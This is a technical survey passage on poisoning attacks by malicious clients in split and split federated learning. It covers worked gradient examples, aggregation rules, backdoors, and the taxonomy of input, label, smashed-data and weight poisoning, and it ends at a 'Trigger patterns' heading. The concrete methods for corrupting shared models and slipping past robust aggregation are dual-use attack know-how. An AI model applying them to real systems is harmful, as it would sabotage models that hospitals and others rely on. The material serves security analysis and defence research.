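# Poisoning attacks by malicious clients in split learning: inputs, labels, smashed data, weights and their combinations

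## How split training works and what a client controls

Split learning (SL) trains one neural network on data that several parties hold and cannot pool. Each party, or client, keeps its data and runs the first few layers of the network on it, and a central server runs the remaining layers. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed the method for fields such as health care and finance, where labelled data is scarce and privacy rules make it hard to share. The usual example is a group of hospitals that want a shared model for reading scans.

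Federated learning is the better-known answer to the same problem. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), every client trains the whole network on its own data and a server averages the results. This is a heavy computational load for a small clinic or a phone. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a test in which 100 clients trained an image classifier. Each client needed 29.4 teraflops of computation under federated learning and about 0.15 under SL. SL doesn't always reduce traffic, however. In another of the paper's comparisons, it moved twice as much data per client as federated learning with 100 clients but half as much with 500.

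All of this assumes that the clients do their part honestly. A malicious client can alter its training inputs, its labels, the numbers it sends to the server or the weights of its own layers. (A malicious server, which might try to reconstruct the clients' private data, is a different problem. Studies of malicious clients generally assume an honest server.)

### One training step

The cut layer is where the network divides. The layers before it form the client-side model, and the layers after it form the server-side model. Some papers call these the bottom model and the top model.

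Suppose a hospital holds a scan *x* with the label *y*. It runs the scan through its layers and gets *z*, the output of the cut layer, called smashed data. In the basic form of SL, it sends *z* and *y* to the server. The server runs *z* through its own layers, gets a prediction *ŷ*, and computes a loss, a number that grows as *ŷ* gets further from *y*. It then calculates the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with a small change in each of its weights, and adjusts those weights to reduce the loss. It also calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to *z* and returns it to the hospital, which uses it to calculate the gradients for its own weights and adjust them.

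In a toy model with one weight on each side, suppose the client's weight is 2 and its input is 3, so it sends the server smashed data of 6. The server's weight is 0.5, so the prediction is 3. The label is 5, so the loss, half the squared error, is 2. Its gradient is −2 with respect to the prediction, −12 (−2 × 6) with respect to the server's weight, and −1 (−2 × 0.5) with respect to the smashed data. The server sends the −1 back to the client, which multiplies it by its input to get a gradient of −3 for its own weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the server's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62 and the client's from 2 to 2.03, and the prediction for the same input moves from 3 to about 3.8.

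The client supplies the smashed data (6) and the label (5), which are both used to compute the server's gradient, 6 × (3 − 5) = −12. The client can therefore influence the server's weight without accessing it directly.

Gupta and Raskar show that this exchange gives exactly the same result as ordinary training on one machine if the data order and initial weights are the same. Their proof assumes that *z* is the output of the client's layers on a real input. The server cannot confirm this because it has neither the input nor the client's weights. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify the training process among the method's main weaknesses.

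### A round of split federated learning

In the original design of split learning, clients take turns training, so all but one sit idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, let clients train in parallel and added the averaging step from federated learning. Most poisoning research on split networks uses this design, called split federated learning (SFL).

SFL has two servers. The main server trains the server-side model. The fed server merges the clients' copies of the client-side model and never handles the data or anything computed from an individual scan. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, set out a round in five steps:

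1. The fed server broadcasts the current client-side weights. Every client receives the same copy, malicious clients included.
2. Each client runs its data through those layers and sends the smashed data, with the labels, to the main server. Other clients and the fed server receive neither.
3. The main server finishes the forward pass for each client and computes two gradients. It returns the gradient for the smashed data to the client it came from. It keeps the gradient for its own weights, merges it with those from the other clients' data, and updates the server-side model. No client receives the new server-side weights.
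4. Each client uses the returned gradient to update its client-side weights and sends them to the fed server. The main server does not get them.
5. The fed server merges the clients' weights into one client-side model, which it broadcasts at the start of the next round.

Thapa and colleagues present this separation as a privacy benefit, because the main server would need the client-side weights, which it doesn't have, to reconstruct a patient's scan from smashed data. They concede that the protection weakens when the client-side model is small. But Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZORRO* that manipulation becomes hard to detect when no party has access to the full model. In SFL, the main server could notice odd smashed data and the fed server could notice odd weights, but neither can check one against the other unless the two servers share what they hold.

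Thapa and colleagues describe two versions of step 3 in the original design. In SFLV1, the main server averages the updates from all clients. In SFLV2, it keeps a single server-side model and updates it with one client's smashed data at a time, in random order. They offered SFLV2 in the hope of better accuracy, but it also removes the averaging that would dilute a malicious client's contribution to the server-side model.

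For privacy, each client in this design also clips its gradients to a maximum size and adds random noise before it updates its weights. Because each client does its own clipping, this limits the damage only from clients that follow the procedure.

### Turns, U-shapes and vertical data

Sequential SL has no fed server. A client trains, then the next client takes over its weights and continues training. Gupta and Raskar describe two ways to transfer the weights. The next client can download them directly from the previous client, or the previous client can upload an encrypted file for the next to fetch. The encryption protects the client's model and presumably also keeps the server from inspecting it. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) describes the order as circular, with the first client following the last.

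A malicious client's changes to its weights reach the next client in full, whereas SFL would average them with honest clients' weights. But the honest clients that follow train on the altered weights and may undo some of the change before the attacker's next turn.

In both forms described so far, the server receives the labels, and in medicine the label may be the diagnosis. The U-shaped form keeps the labels with the client by giving it the last layers as well as the first. Sheybani and colleagues call the three parts head, backbone and tail. The client runs the head and sends smashed data to the server. The server runs the backbone and sends its output back. The client then runs the tail and computes the loss from the prediction and the label. The backward pass starts at the client, which sends the server a gradient for the backbone's output. After training, the client hands its head and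 tail to the next client.

In U-shaped SL the labels never leave the client, so a false label affects the server only through the gradient the client sends. A malicious client can also tamper with that gradient directly, which it cannot do when the server computes the loss. Sheybani and colleagues note that clients can use poisoned gradients to plant hidden behaviour in the shared network. SFL can also be U-shaped, as Thapa and colleagues note, but attacks on SFL usually assume that clients send their labels.

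In vertical SL the clients hold different facts about the same people, whereas in the other forms each client holds complete records of different people. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre with images and a pathology centre with test results. Each centre runs its own partial network up to its own cut layer, and the server trains the remaining layers on the two outputs joined end to end. Their vertical form shares labels, though they do not specify who holds them. In a given deployment a client may hold only features, and then it has no labels to falsify. There is also no obvious way to merge the client-side models, since one processes images and the other processes test results. A malicious client does, however, contribute part of every example the server trains on.

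The table lists what a malicious client can alter in each form, based on which party computes what. It does not cover how well any alteration works.

| Form | Inputs | Labels | Smashed data | Client-side weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential SL | Its own records | Yes; the server receives them | Yes | Yes; the next client starts from them |
| SFL | Its own records | Yes; the main server receives them | Yes | Yes; the fed server merges them with the others' |
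| U-shaped SL, in turns | Its own records | Yes; they stay with the client and act through the gradient it sends | Yes | Yes, head and tail; the next client starts from them |
| Vertical SL | Its own features of shared records | Only if it holds them | Its own part of the joined vector | Yes, but no other client receives them |

### What attackers aim for, and the measures of success

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model worse in general. Wan and colleagues define their attackers' objective as minimising the accuracy of the global model. A more selective attacker wants errors on one class, for instance making a scan reader miss one kind of tumour while it does well on everything else. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) presents a defence for SFL designed around this possibility, which tries to infer which classes each suspicious client is attacking before discarding anything.

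The third aim is a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and trains the model to predict a chosen class whenever the trigger appears. Sheybani and colleagues distinguish this from general sabotage by requiring the attacker to leave accuracy on ordinary inputs roughly intact, because a visible drop would lead the other participants to discover the attack and repeat the training.

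For general sabotage, the standard measure is accuracy loss, which is test accuracy without the attack minus test accuracy with it, in percentage points, under the same defence. Khan and colleagues chose this difference over the final accuracy because different models and cut layers start from different levels. The starting level also depends on the defence. Wan and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With no attack, their model reached 72.79% when the servers merged updates by the median and 52.13% when they used the Krum rule. An attack that lowered accuracy by 20 points under the median would therefore still leave a slightly more accurate model than Krum gives with no attack. Accuracy loss alone doesn't show this, so it should be reported with the starting accuracy.

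Accuracy loss is also a poor measure of selective attacks. With ten equally common classes, a model that gets one class entirely wrong loses at most ten points of accuracy, so errors on individual classes need to be counted separately. Backdoors are measured by attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and almost no accuracy loss, so ranking backdoors and sabotage attacks on one scale is pointless.

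Results also depend on the share of malicious clients. Khan and colleagues made 20 of 100 clients malicious and called that share practical in current deployments. Wan and colleagues also used 20%, to match earlier work, as did Xie and colleagues. This conventional share is fairly generous to the attacker. One hostile hospital in a group of five would reach it, but an attacker controlling a fifth of the phones in a large network seems much less likely. The share of malicious clients also doesn't fully determine their influence, since plain averaging usually gives more weight to clients with more data.

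### How servers merge many updates into one

The formula in steps 3 and 5 of the SFL round is the aggregation rule. Four rules recur in the experiments.

Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced, takes the mean of the clients' values, weighted by the size of each client's dataset. The median takes the middle value for each network weight separately. The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately, dropping a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averaging the rest. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean as protection against machines that send arbitrary values.

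*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed Krum, which scores each client's update as a whole. With *n* clients and up to *f* attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Its proof requires *n* to exceed 2*f* + 2, so a group needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker.

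Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data and a single weight to merge. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.2, and the attacker sends 10.

- The mean is 2.96.
- The median is 1.2.
- The trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end, is about 1.27.
- Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. The lowest total, 0.02, belongs to 1.1, so the merged value is 1.1.

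The mean fails completely here. An attacker that knew the honest values could send −4.8 and make the mean exactly 0. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues prove that under any fixed weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight, one attacker with full knowledge can produce any result it chooses.

The other three rules limit the damage without removing it. If the attacker sends 0.9 instead of 10, the value looks ordinary, but the median and the trimmed mean both fall to 1.1, below the honest average. Yin and colleagues show that some error of this kind is unavoidable. For strongly convex problems, where the loss has a single lowest point, no method can bring the error below the order of α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*), where α is the malicious share, *m* is the number of machines and *n* is the number of data points on each. Adding machines shrinks only the second term. Neural networks are not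 strongly convex, so the formula is at best a guide to them.

Both theories also assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, but real clients' distributions often differ (non-IID data). The honest client that sent 1.5 might be a hospital with unusual patients. Against the original attack, its Krum score is 0.25, while the other honest clients score 0.05 or less, so Krum ranks it as the most suspicious of the four. Krum also discards the work of all but one client, which probably explains much of the low accuracy that Wan and colleagues recorded without an attack.

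The experiments sometimes give the defender information that a real server would not have. For example, Khan and colleagues set the trimmed mean to drop as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, but someone running a real system would not know that number.

The effect of an aggregation rule also depends on where in the round it applies. Xie and Lyu (2025) argue in *HealSplit* that defences from federated learning are much less effective in SFL because they assume access to each client's complete model update. In SFL the fed server gets only the client-side part. Wan and colleagues apply the same rule at both servers, so the main server filters its gradients as well. Khan and colleagues apply the trimmed mean and the median only to the client-side models, and leave out the version of SFL that merges server-side models. In a system like theirs, the aggregation rule does not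 control how a client's smashed data and labels affect the server's weights.

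## The four points of manipulation, defined and compared

The papers on the HealSplit defence (Xie and Lyu, November 2025) and TOFD (Xie and colleagues, August 2026) define the four manipulations almost identically. As before, *x*, *y* and *z* are the input, label and smashed data. *K* is the number of classes, which are numbered from 0, and θ stands for the client-side weights.

- Data poisoning replaces *x* with *x* + δx and leaves *y* alone.
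- Label poisoning replaces *y* with (*y* + δy) mod *K* and leaves *x* alone.
- Smashed-data poisoning replaces *z* with *z* + δz before the client sends it.
- Weight poisoning replaces θ with θ + Δθ before the fed server merges the clients' models.

The "mod *K*" makes the class numbers wrap around. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a shift of 1 turns a 3 into a 4 and a 9 into a 0.

These formulas specify little beyond where the change enters. They don't limit the size of δx, δz or Δθ, and any replacement equals the original plus some difference, so swapping a scan for random noise counts as data poisoning just as altering a few pixels does. The label formula also covers different kinds of attack. A constant δy moves every class to another one, drawing δy at random for each record mislabels at random, and setting δy to zero for all classes except one attacks only that class. To turn a formula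 into an attack, the attacker still needs a rule for choosing the change.

### One training step under each manipulation

A toy model with one weight on each side is enough to show how the four differ. The client computes *z* = *wx*. The server computes *p* = sigmoid(*vz*), its estimated probability that the right answer is 1. (The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.731 for 1 and 0.269 for −1.) Let *x*, *w* and *v* all equal 1, and let the true label *y* be 1. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of model, the gradients are:

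- for *v*: (*p* − *y*) × *z*
- for *z*, which the server returns to the client: (*p* − *y*) × *v*
- for *w*: the returned gradient × *x*

A negative gradient raises a weight, and both weights ought to rise here, because a larger *v* or *w* brings *p* closer to 1.

| Case | The server receives | *p* | Gradient for *v* | Gradient returned | Gradient for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | *z* = 1, *y* = 1 | 0.731 | −0.269 | −0.269 | −0.269 |
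| Label changed to 0 | *z* = 1, *y* = 0 | 0.731 | +0.731 | +0.731 | +0.731 |
| δx = −2 | *z* = −1, *y* = 1 | 0.269 | +0.731 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| δz = −2 | *z* = −1, *y* = 1 | 0.269 | +0.731 | −0.731 | −0.731 |

The false label changes *p* − *y* from −0.269 to +0.731, which reverses the sign of all three gradients, so both weights fall when they should rise.

The altered input has the same effect on both weights as the false label. The client feeds in −1, so the server receives *z* = −1 and returns −0.731, which the client multiplies by its altered input to get +0.731. The two attacks match exactly because the toy model is symmetric, so training it to assign −1 to class 1 has the same effect as training it to assign 1 to class 0. A real network has no such symmetry, so the two attacks would generally give different gradients.

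With δz = −2, the server receives the same numbers as it did with the altered input, and *v* moves by the same amount in the wrong direction. But the client computed its smashed data from the true input, so it multiplies the returned gradient, −0.731, by 1. Its own weight still moves in the right direction, and by more than it would have without the attack. This result depends partly on the toy example, in which the returned gradient has the same sign whatever *z* is. In a deeper network, the server calculates the gradient at the false *z* while the client applies it at the true one, so the client's update could be useful or harmful. The result also depends on the client doing the rest of the step honestly, because a client that also tampers with its own update is poisoning its weights too.

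In SFL, honest clients dilute these attacks. Suppose four honest clients send the clean example and the main server averages the five gradients for *v*. Under any of the three attacks in the table, the average is (0.731 − 4 × 0.269) / 5, or about −0.07, so the server's weight still rises, but at about a quarter of its normal speed. For a given *z*, the effect of a false label is limited because |*p* − *y*| never exceeds 1, but smashed data has no built-in limit. With δz = −11, the server receives −10, the attacker's gradient for *v* is about +10, and the average becomes about +1.8, so one malicious client in five reverses the update.

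Weight poisoning takes effect one round later. Suppose the same five clients have equal amounts of data and, ignoring the small honest updates, all finish the round with *w* = 1. The attacker has sent correct smashed data and a correct label, so the server's weight is unharmed. But it submits *w* = −9 to the fed server, and the mean becomes (4 × 1 − 9) / 5 = −1. In the next round every client starts from −1. An honest client with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 sends *z* = −1, and the gradients are +0.731 for *v* and −0.731 for *w*. These match the last row of the table because the honest client sends the same smashed data that a smashed-data attacker would have sent. Since all the honest clients do this, averaging at the main server no longer dilutes the effect.

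The honest clients start to raise *w* again, but meanwhile the main server is adjusting *v* to suit a client-side model that reverses the sign of every input. This adjustment is correct for the data the server receives. A network might recover from one such round, but an attacker that submits a new false weight every round can keep the two halves from converging. In sequential SL, which has no averaging, the next client would start from −9, and its gradient for *v* would be about +9.

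The table below shows when each manipulation reaches each half of the model in SFL, assuming that clients send their labels to the main server.

| Manipulation | Client-side model | Server-side model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once in the attacker's copy; in everyone's after the merge | At once |
| Labels | At once in the attacker's copy; in everyone's after the merge | At once |
| Smashed data | Later, if the damaged server-side model starts returning misleading gradients | At once |
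| Weights | At the merge | One round later, through honest clients' smashed data |

The delayed effect of smashed-data poisoning also appears in the toy example. As long as *v* is positive, honest clients receive gradients with the right sign. If the attack pushes *v* below zero, the returned gradient changes sign and honest clients start lowering *w*.

### Data poisoning as a limited change to smashed data

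The server could not tell δx = −2 from δz = −2, and in general every change to the inputs has a counterpart in the smashed data that gives the server identical numbers. If *g* is the client-side model and *z* = *g*(*x*), a client that feeds in *x* + δx sends *g*(*x* + δx), which equals *z* + δz with δz = *g*(*x* + δx) − *g*(*x*).

The reverse doesn't hold, because changing the input can only produce values that the client's layers can output. Many networks pass a layer's output through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the cut comes after ReLU, no input will make the client-side model output −1, but a client that edits its smashed data can simply send −1. The input can also have fewer dimensions than the smashed data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a first layer with 64 filters at full resolution turns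 it into 65,536. An attacker who changes only the image can therefore reach only a small part of the possible outputs. The toy example doesn't show these limits because its client has one linear output and can produce any *z*.

An attacker who can edit smashed data has at least as many options for poisoning the server-side model as one who can edit only inputs, but smashed-data poisoning is not necessarily more damaging in practice. The extra options include values that no honest client could send, which might make them easier to notice, and the attacker has to know which ones would do harm. Altered inputs also corrupt the client-side weights without further tampering, and they require less access. Someone who can edit a hospital's files but not its training software can poison inputs and labels, while poisoning smashed data or weights requires control of the software or of what it sends.

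The equivalence also helps to assess a claim TOFD relies on. Xie and colleagues argue that perturbations from any source tend to appear as anomalies in the smashed data, where the main server can intercept them. This is reasonable for inputs. A false label alone leaves *z* unchanged and makes only its pairing with the label odd, but TOFD can still detect this because it sorts smashed data by label before comparing clients. The claim fits weight poisoning less well. In the toy example, all five clients send −1 in the round after the attack, so the attacker looks no different from the rest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that malicious client-side models can still contaminate training through the merge after the server has filtered the smashed data.

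### Where the four classes came from

*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; published online November 2024) introduced this set of four. Wu and colleagues tested three attacks already well known in federated learning (dataset, label and weight poisoning) on split federated learning. They then added smash poisoning, their name for an attack designed for the split architecture, and combined it with each of the other three.

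Their smash poisoning was narrower than the formula *z* + δz. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a gradient ascent method in which the attacker uses gradients from earlier rounds to shift the smashed data in a direction that raises the loss. Xie and Lyu later used a broader definition that still involves altering the smashed data but doesn't require gradient ascent.

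Wu and colleagues compared the effects of all four points of manipulation in one system, but most of the four had been studied before. Khan and colleagues studied poisoned client-side models in SFL in 2022. Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta tested label flipping on both versions of SFL in a paper from the same year. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (Ismail and Shukla, 2023) claims to be the earliest attempt to study data poisoning in SFL, which is doubtful because Xie and Lyu credit the label class to both papers. The novelty of smash poisoning is also debatable. Wan and colleagues released MISA in December 2023, almost a year before Wu and colleagues' paper appeared, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes it as adding statistically crafted perturbations to smashed data.

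### Competing classifications

The term "data poisoning" causes the most confusion. In the definitions above, it means changed inputs with unchanged labels. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) uses it for any change to the training data, including labels, and contrasts it with model poisoning, which alters the learning process directly. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also applies it to clients that alter the model parameters they send. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* applies it to both label flipping and smashed-data poisoning. Xie and Lyu use it for all the attacks together in their abstract, but for changed inputs in their definitions. Ismail and Shukla use it for changed labels, which this report calls label poisoning. Two papers that report results for data poisoning may therefore have tested different attacks.

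Federated-learning surveys also distinguish clean-label from dirty-label attacks, according to whether the attacker tampers with the labels. This distinction is similar to the one between data poisoning and label poisoning, but not exactly the same. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* describes clean-label attackers as facing a certification process that guarantees accurate labels and requires any change to be imperceptible. The data-poisoning formula *x* + δx requires only that the label stay the same. If δx turns a picture of a cat into noise, the label is still "cat" but is no longer accurate. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* adds that dirty labels are generally easier to detect, since their mismatch with the data is more apparent. This difference is smaller in SL, because the server never sees the data it would need to check the labels.

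Shabbir and colleagues sort poisoning and backdoor attacks on SL into label flipping, embedding poisoning (embeddings are smashed data), client-side backdoors and server-side backdoors. Some attacks fit two of these categories, because the first two are defined by what the attacker changes and the last two by the attacker's goal and whether the attacker is the client or the server. For example, they describe VILLAIN, in which a client plants a backdoor by altering its smashed data, as embedding poisoning, but their summary table lists it as a backdoor attack.

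Weight poisoning has no group of its own. Shabbir and colleagues mention that a client may hide a trigger in "model components", but a client that submits bad weights only to lower accuracy doesn't fit any of the four groups. Their formal definition is narrower still, describing poisoning as a function that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*′, *y*′), after which the system trains on the altered set as usual. This covers inputs and labels but leaves out smashed data, although embedding poisoning is on their list.

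*Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025; a different Khan from the 2022 study of SFL) first divides poisoning by the attacker's goal into targeted attacks, which cause errors on a chosen class, and untargeted attacks, which lower accuracy in general. It then divides targeted attacks into data poisoning, with clean-label and dirty-label subtypes, and model poisoning. Model poisoning includes changes to the intermediate outputs, gradients or hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) that client and server exchange, so it covers both smashed-data and weight poisoning.

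This arrangement has two problems. First, model poisoning is a branch of targeted attacks, so there is no natural place for an attack that corrupts weights or smashed data to damage the whole model. MISA is such an attack, yet Khan and Michalas list it under model poisoning. Second, the classification of attacks on smashed data is inconsistent. Replacing a client's smashed data with a trigger vector would be model poisoning by their own definition, but their table appears to list such an attack under data poisoning.

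Disagreements like these are common. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* classifies MISA as smashed-data poisoning, a form of data poisoning, but also notes that the attack manipulates the client-side model. In the four-class scheme, MISA combines smashed-data and weight poisoning. Khan and Michalas classify AdvUSL, an attack on U-shaped SL, as model poisoning. Shabbir and colleagues classify it as an adversarial attack, a separate category for small perturbations that make a model misclassify. Unlike the four poisoning formulas, that category limits how large a perturbation may be.

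The four-class scheme handles these cases better because it classifies attacks only by which quantity the client changed. That is also the most useful distinction for predicting damage to the two halves of the network. In the worked step, changing the smashed data and changing the weights gave different results, although the division into data and model poisoning would treat them as the same kind of attack.

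### Point of entry and goal

The formulas specify only the point of entry, so the goal has to be stated separately. An attacker can pursue the same goal from several entry points. *SecureSplit* (2026) and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), which both propose defences against backdoors, assume that a malicious client may plant its trigger either in its local data or in the smashed data it sends. A client can also plant a backdoor through its weights. Shabbir and colleagues describe how a client in U-shaped SL can train its layers on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, then pass them to honest clients, who unknowingly build on them.

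An attacker can also use one point of manipulation for several goals. A client that falsifies labels can relabel records at random to degrade the model overall, relabel only records of one class to cause errors on that class, or relabel only records that carry its trigger to plant a backdoor.

Shabbir and colleagues define a backdoor independently of how the attacker introduces it. The attacker wants weights that minimise the sum of the ordinary loss on clean examples and λ times the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen label. λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal accuracy.

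The textbook backdoor uses two of the four manipulations. The attacker adds a trigger to some inputs and changes their labels to a chosen class. Under Xie and Lyu's definitions this is both data and label poisoning, though most of the literature calls it data poisoning. In vertical SL, a client may hold no labels to change. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes how attackers work without them by inferring which records already belong to the chosen class, so that they can add the trigger to those records without changing any labels.

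### What the four classes leave out

The four formulas don't cover everything a malicious client can do. In U-shaped SL, for example, a client can send a false gradient, which is neither smashed data nor a weight. Khan and Michalas's broader category of model poisoning does include gradients.

The formulas also cover only changes to existing records, but a client can add new ones. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists attacks that use generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic synthetic data, and attacks that bring in data from outside. Treating a new record as an old one plus a very large δx doesn't account for the increase in the number of records. That number matters because federated averaging weights clients by dataset size, so a client that adds records gains influence over the merged model. It could gain the same influence by overstating the size of its dataset,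 without changing any of the four quantities.

All four classes concern training, but some attacks also need a change when the model is in use. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes PPoison, in which the client adds a switchable layer that transforms its smashed data. Predictions are normal while the layer is off, but when it is on, the server-side model assigns any input to the attacker's class. To trigger a backdoor through smashed data, the attacker has to control a client at the time of the prediction, whereas anyone who can get the system to process an image can trigger a backdoor that responds to a pattern in the image.

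Each formula describes one client's change at one moment. It doesn't specify how many clients are malicious, whether they coordinate, or in which rounds they act. Timing can matter a good deal, as Wu and colleagues found that some attacks kept lowering accuracy after the attackers had stopped.

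## Data poisoning: changing the training inputs

A client that poisons its data can otherwise follow the protocol honestly. It sends the smashed data for the altered record *x* + δx with its true label, then applies the gradient it gets back. The server computes the correct loss and gradient for the smashed data and label it received, but both halves of the network learn from a false record.

The damage depends on the size of δx. In the toy model from the previous section, δx = −0.1 changes the malicious client's gradient for the server's weight only from −0.269 to −0.260. If the main server averages this with the gradients of four honest clients, the attack reduces the increase in its weight by less than 1%. Setting δx = −11 reverses the update, as the same change did when the client applied it to the smashed data.

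For real networks, Xie and colleagues make a similar assumption in their convergence proof for TOFD, that the gradient changes by at most a constant *L* times the change in the smashed data. If the client-side model also amplifies any change to its input by at most a factor *M*, the gradient changes by at most *L* × *M* × ‖δx‖, where ‖δx‖ is the size of the perturbation. This is only an upper bound, and both constants may be large in a deep network. Still, an attacker who keeps δx small has to find changes to which the network is unusually sensitive, or repeat the change across many records.

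The main server never sees the altered input. It could try to reconstruct the image from the smashed data, but that would be the privacy attack the design is meant to prevent. The server can't enforce even basic limits on input values. An ordinary greyscale image file stores brightness values from 0 to 255, but a client that controls its own software can feed any number into its layers.

The fed server is no better placed, since it has only the clients' first layers. *FedNIA* (2025), a defence for federated learning, feeds random noise to the clients' complete models and analyses the activations. In SFL, a fed server could do this only for the layers before the cut.

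### Large perturbations that ruin accuracy

The crudest approach is to make the inputs useless. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists random noise and random inputs among untargeted attacks. Researchers have also tested untargeted input poisoning in split training, and HealSplit reports the most striking result.

Xie and Lyu trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, using ten clients, two of them malicious. With plain federated averaging, data poisoning cut accuracy from 96.90% to 10.12%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

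The TOFD paper reports almost the same result on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without a defence, accuracy fell by about 85 points to 10.73% when the data was evenly distributed, and by about 83 points to 10.29% when it was non-IID. The collapse therefore also occurs with more than ten clients.

Neither paper reports the size of the perturbation, and the formula they share doesn't limit it. HealSplit lists an attack learning rate of 0.01 and 30,000 "coordinate updates" per round. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so the 30,000 can't refer to the pixels of one image. TOFD also lists an "image update rate" of 10,000, without a definition or unit. If this is a step size, the change to each image also depends on the gradient it multiplies, so the rate alone doesn't show how different the images looked.

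Indirect evidence suggests that the attack was blatant. Anyone who tried the finished model on a few digits would see that it had failed. The malicious clients also seem to have stood out during training. In the TOFD test, Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 91.96%, a loss of about two points. This would have been unlikely if Krum had often picked a malicious client. The median reached 88.85%. The separation was less clear in HealSplit's smaller test, where Krum reached 76.77% and the median 46.42%.

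The trimmed mean, which should remove extreme values, failed in both tests, with 11.12% in HealSplit and 10.28% in TOFD. The malicious updates may still have been extreme if the rule trimmed too few values to remove them all. HealSplit lists a trimming parameter of 10 and a malicious share of 20. If both are percentages, the rule dropped one value at each end, so when two attackers pushed a weight in the same direction, one of their values would have remained.

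Xie and Lyu also observe that poisoned samples form tight clusters in the smashed data, isolated from the honest samples. But their default attack alters the inputs and also directly alters the smashed data, so the clustering may not be due to input poisoning alone.

Both papers test attackers that adapt to the proposed defence. In HealSplit, the attacker tries to give poisoned smashed data the same anomaly scores as clean data. In TOFD, it keeps the shift in its smashed data within the range that the defence tolerates. These tests examine whether the attack can hide from the server. They don't measure how visible the changes to the images are or show what an attacker could achieve by altering inputs alone. The 10% result shows that unlimited input poisoning can destroy an undefended model, but not whether a subtle version would work.

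The abstract of *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* makes dataset poisoning seem less alarming. Wu and colleagues report that most of their seven attacks, single and combined, could disrupt a converged model or keep lowering its accuracy after the attack ended. Their examples are weight poisoning and the combinations of smash poisoning with weight and label poisoning, and none of them includes dataset poisoning.

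This is weak evidence that altered inputs did little. "Most" of seven attacks means at least four, so at least one disruptive attack is unnamed and could be dataset poisoning. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how far the two sets of results disagree.

If they do disagree, timing may be one reason. The phrase "converged models" suggests that Wu and colleagues attacked networks that had already learned their task, whereas in HealSplit's settings the attack begins with training and lasts for all 100 epochs (passes through the training data). A trained network may be harder to damage, particularly if the attack is short. The perturbations may also have differed in size. Architecture could account for part of the difference too, because Wu and colleagues found that robustness depends on the number of clients, where the network is split and the size of the bottleneck,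 a narrow layer that compresses the smashed data.

### Subtle changes under correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes an input slightly and its label remains accurate, so a person checking the record would find nothing wrong. Khan and Michalas describe it as inserting subtly altered inputs that cause the model to learn incorrect representations. For example, an attacker might adjust a picture of a cat so that it still looks like a cat but its features inside the network resemble those of a dog. Training on the picture links dog-like features to the label "cat", so the network may later misclassify a real dog.

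Khan and Michalas consider this particularly dangerous in SL because the server never sees the raw data. But making a change imperceptible helps only if someone might inspect the data, and in SL only the client can. An outsider who has tampered with a hospital's files would want to hide the changes from the staff, whereas a malicious hospital could train on pure noise without the server seeing the images. The hospital has more reason to make its smashed data look normal.

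Those two kinds of stealth can conflict. If the altered cat resembles a dog at the cut layer, its smashed data is labelled "cat" but lies among that of dogs, so a defence that compares smashed data within each class might detect it. If the resemblance appears only in later layers, the smashed data looks normal, but the attacker has to create that resemblance in layers it doesn't have. The client can get some guidance by backpropagating the returned gradient through its own layers to see how a small change in the input would affect the loss. But this guidance is valid only for the current weights, and both halves of the network keep changing.

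There is little experimental evidence for clean-label poisoning in split training. The study that Khan and Michalas cite for it, by Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta, is about label flipping. Shabbir and colleagues have no category for altered inputs with correct labels, apart from backdoors. HealSplit and TOFD leave the labels unchanged but set no limit on δx, so they don't test subtle changes to the inputs. Clean-label poisoning that degrades the model or causes errors on ordinary inputs is so far mostly an idea carried over from centralised and federated learning.

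### Trigger patterns

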